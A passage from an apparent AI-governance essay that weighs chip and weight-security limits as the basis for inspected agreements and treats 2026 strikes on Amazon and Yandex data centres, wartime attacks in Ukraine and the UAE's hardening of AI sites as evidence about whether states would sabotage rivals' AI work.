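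MIRI would set the limit much earlier, on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in one place. Inspectors can count factories and chips more easily than they can judge what a model might soon do. This limit would delay many useful kinds of AI as well as the dangerous ones.

Protecting weights can support an agreement. Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong security could keep a model inside one data centre, where inspectors could watch how its owner used it. If copies might be running elsewhere, the inspectors could not know whether they had seen every use. With inspectors present, a rival would also have less need to steal weights to find out what a model can do. This makes SL5 less threatening than in a race without inspections.

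### The strikes of 2026 as evidence

The strikes on Amazon and Yandex showed that states will attack data centres. Repairs took months, which weakens the claim that recovery is quick, at least after physical damage. But the attackers were already at war, so they had much less to lose than a state that would be starting one. The strikes therefore don't show whether a country would risk war to stop a rival's AI research. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to have little effect on the global AI race because Russia is far behind the leaders.

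Mutual vulnerability did not protect data centres in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia attacked Ukraine's data centres despite the danger to its own. This is weak evidence about peacetime, when governments have more reason to avoid striking first.

The UAE's response is more relevant to the sabotage argument, because the government plans to keep its AI sites, spread them out and harden them. A stronger country that believed its survival depended on AI would probably do the same, and its rivals would then have to decide whether to act before the work was finished.

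Covert sabotage in peacetime would be a closer test, but there is almost no public record of it at AI sites. Harris and Harris did not say who was behind the one failed attempt they knew of, or whether it was meant to slow AI research.
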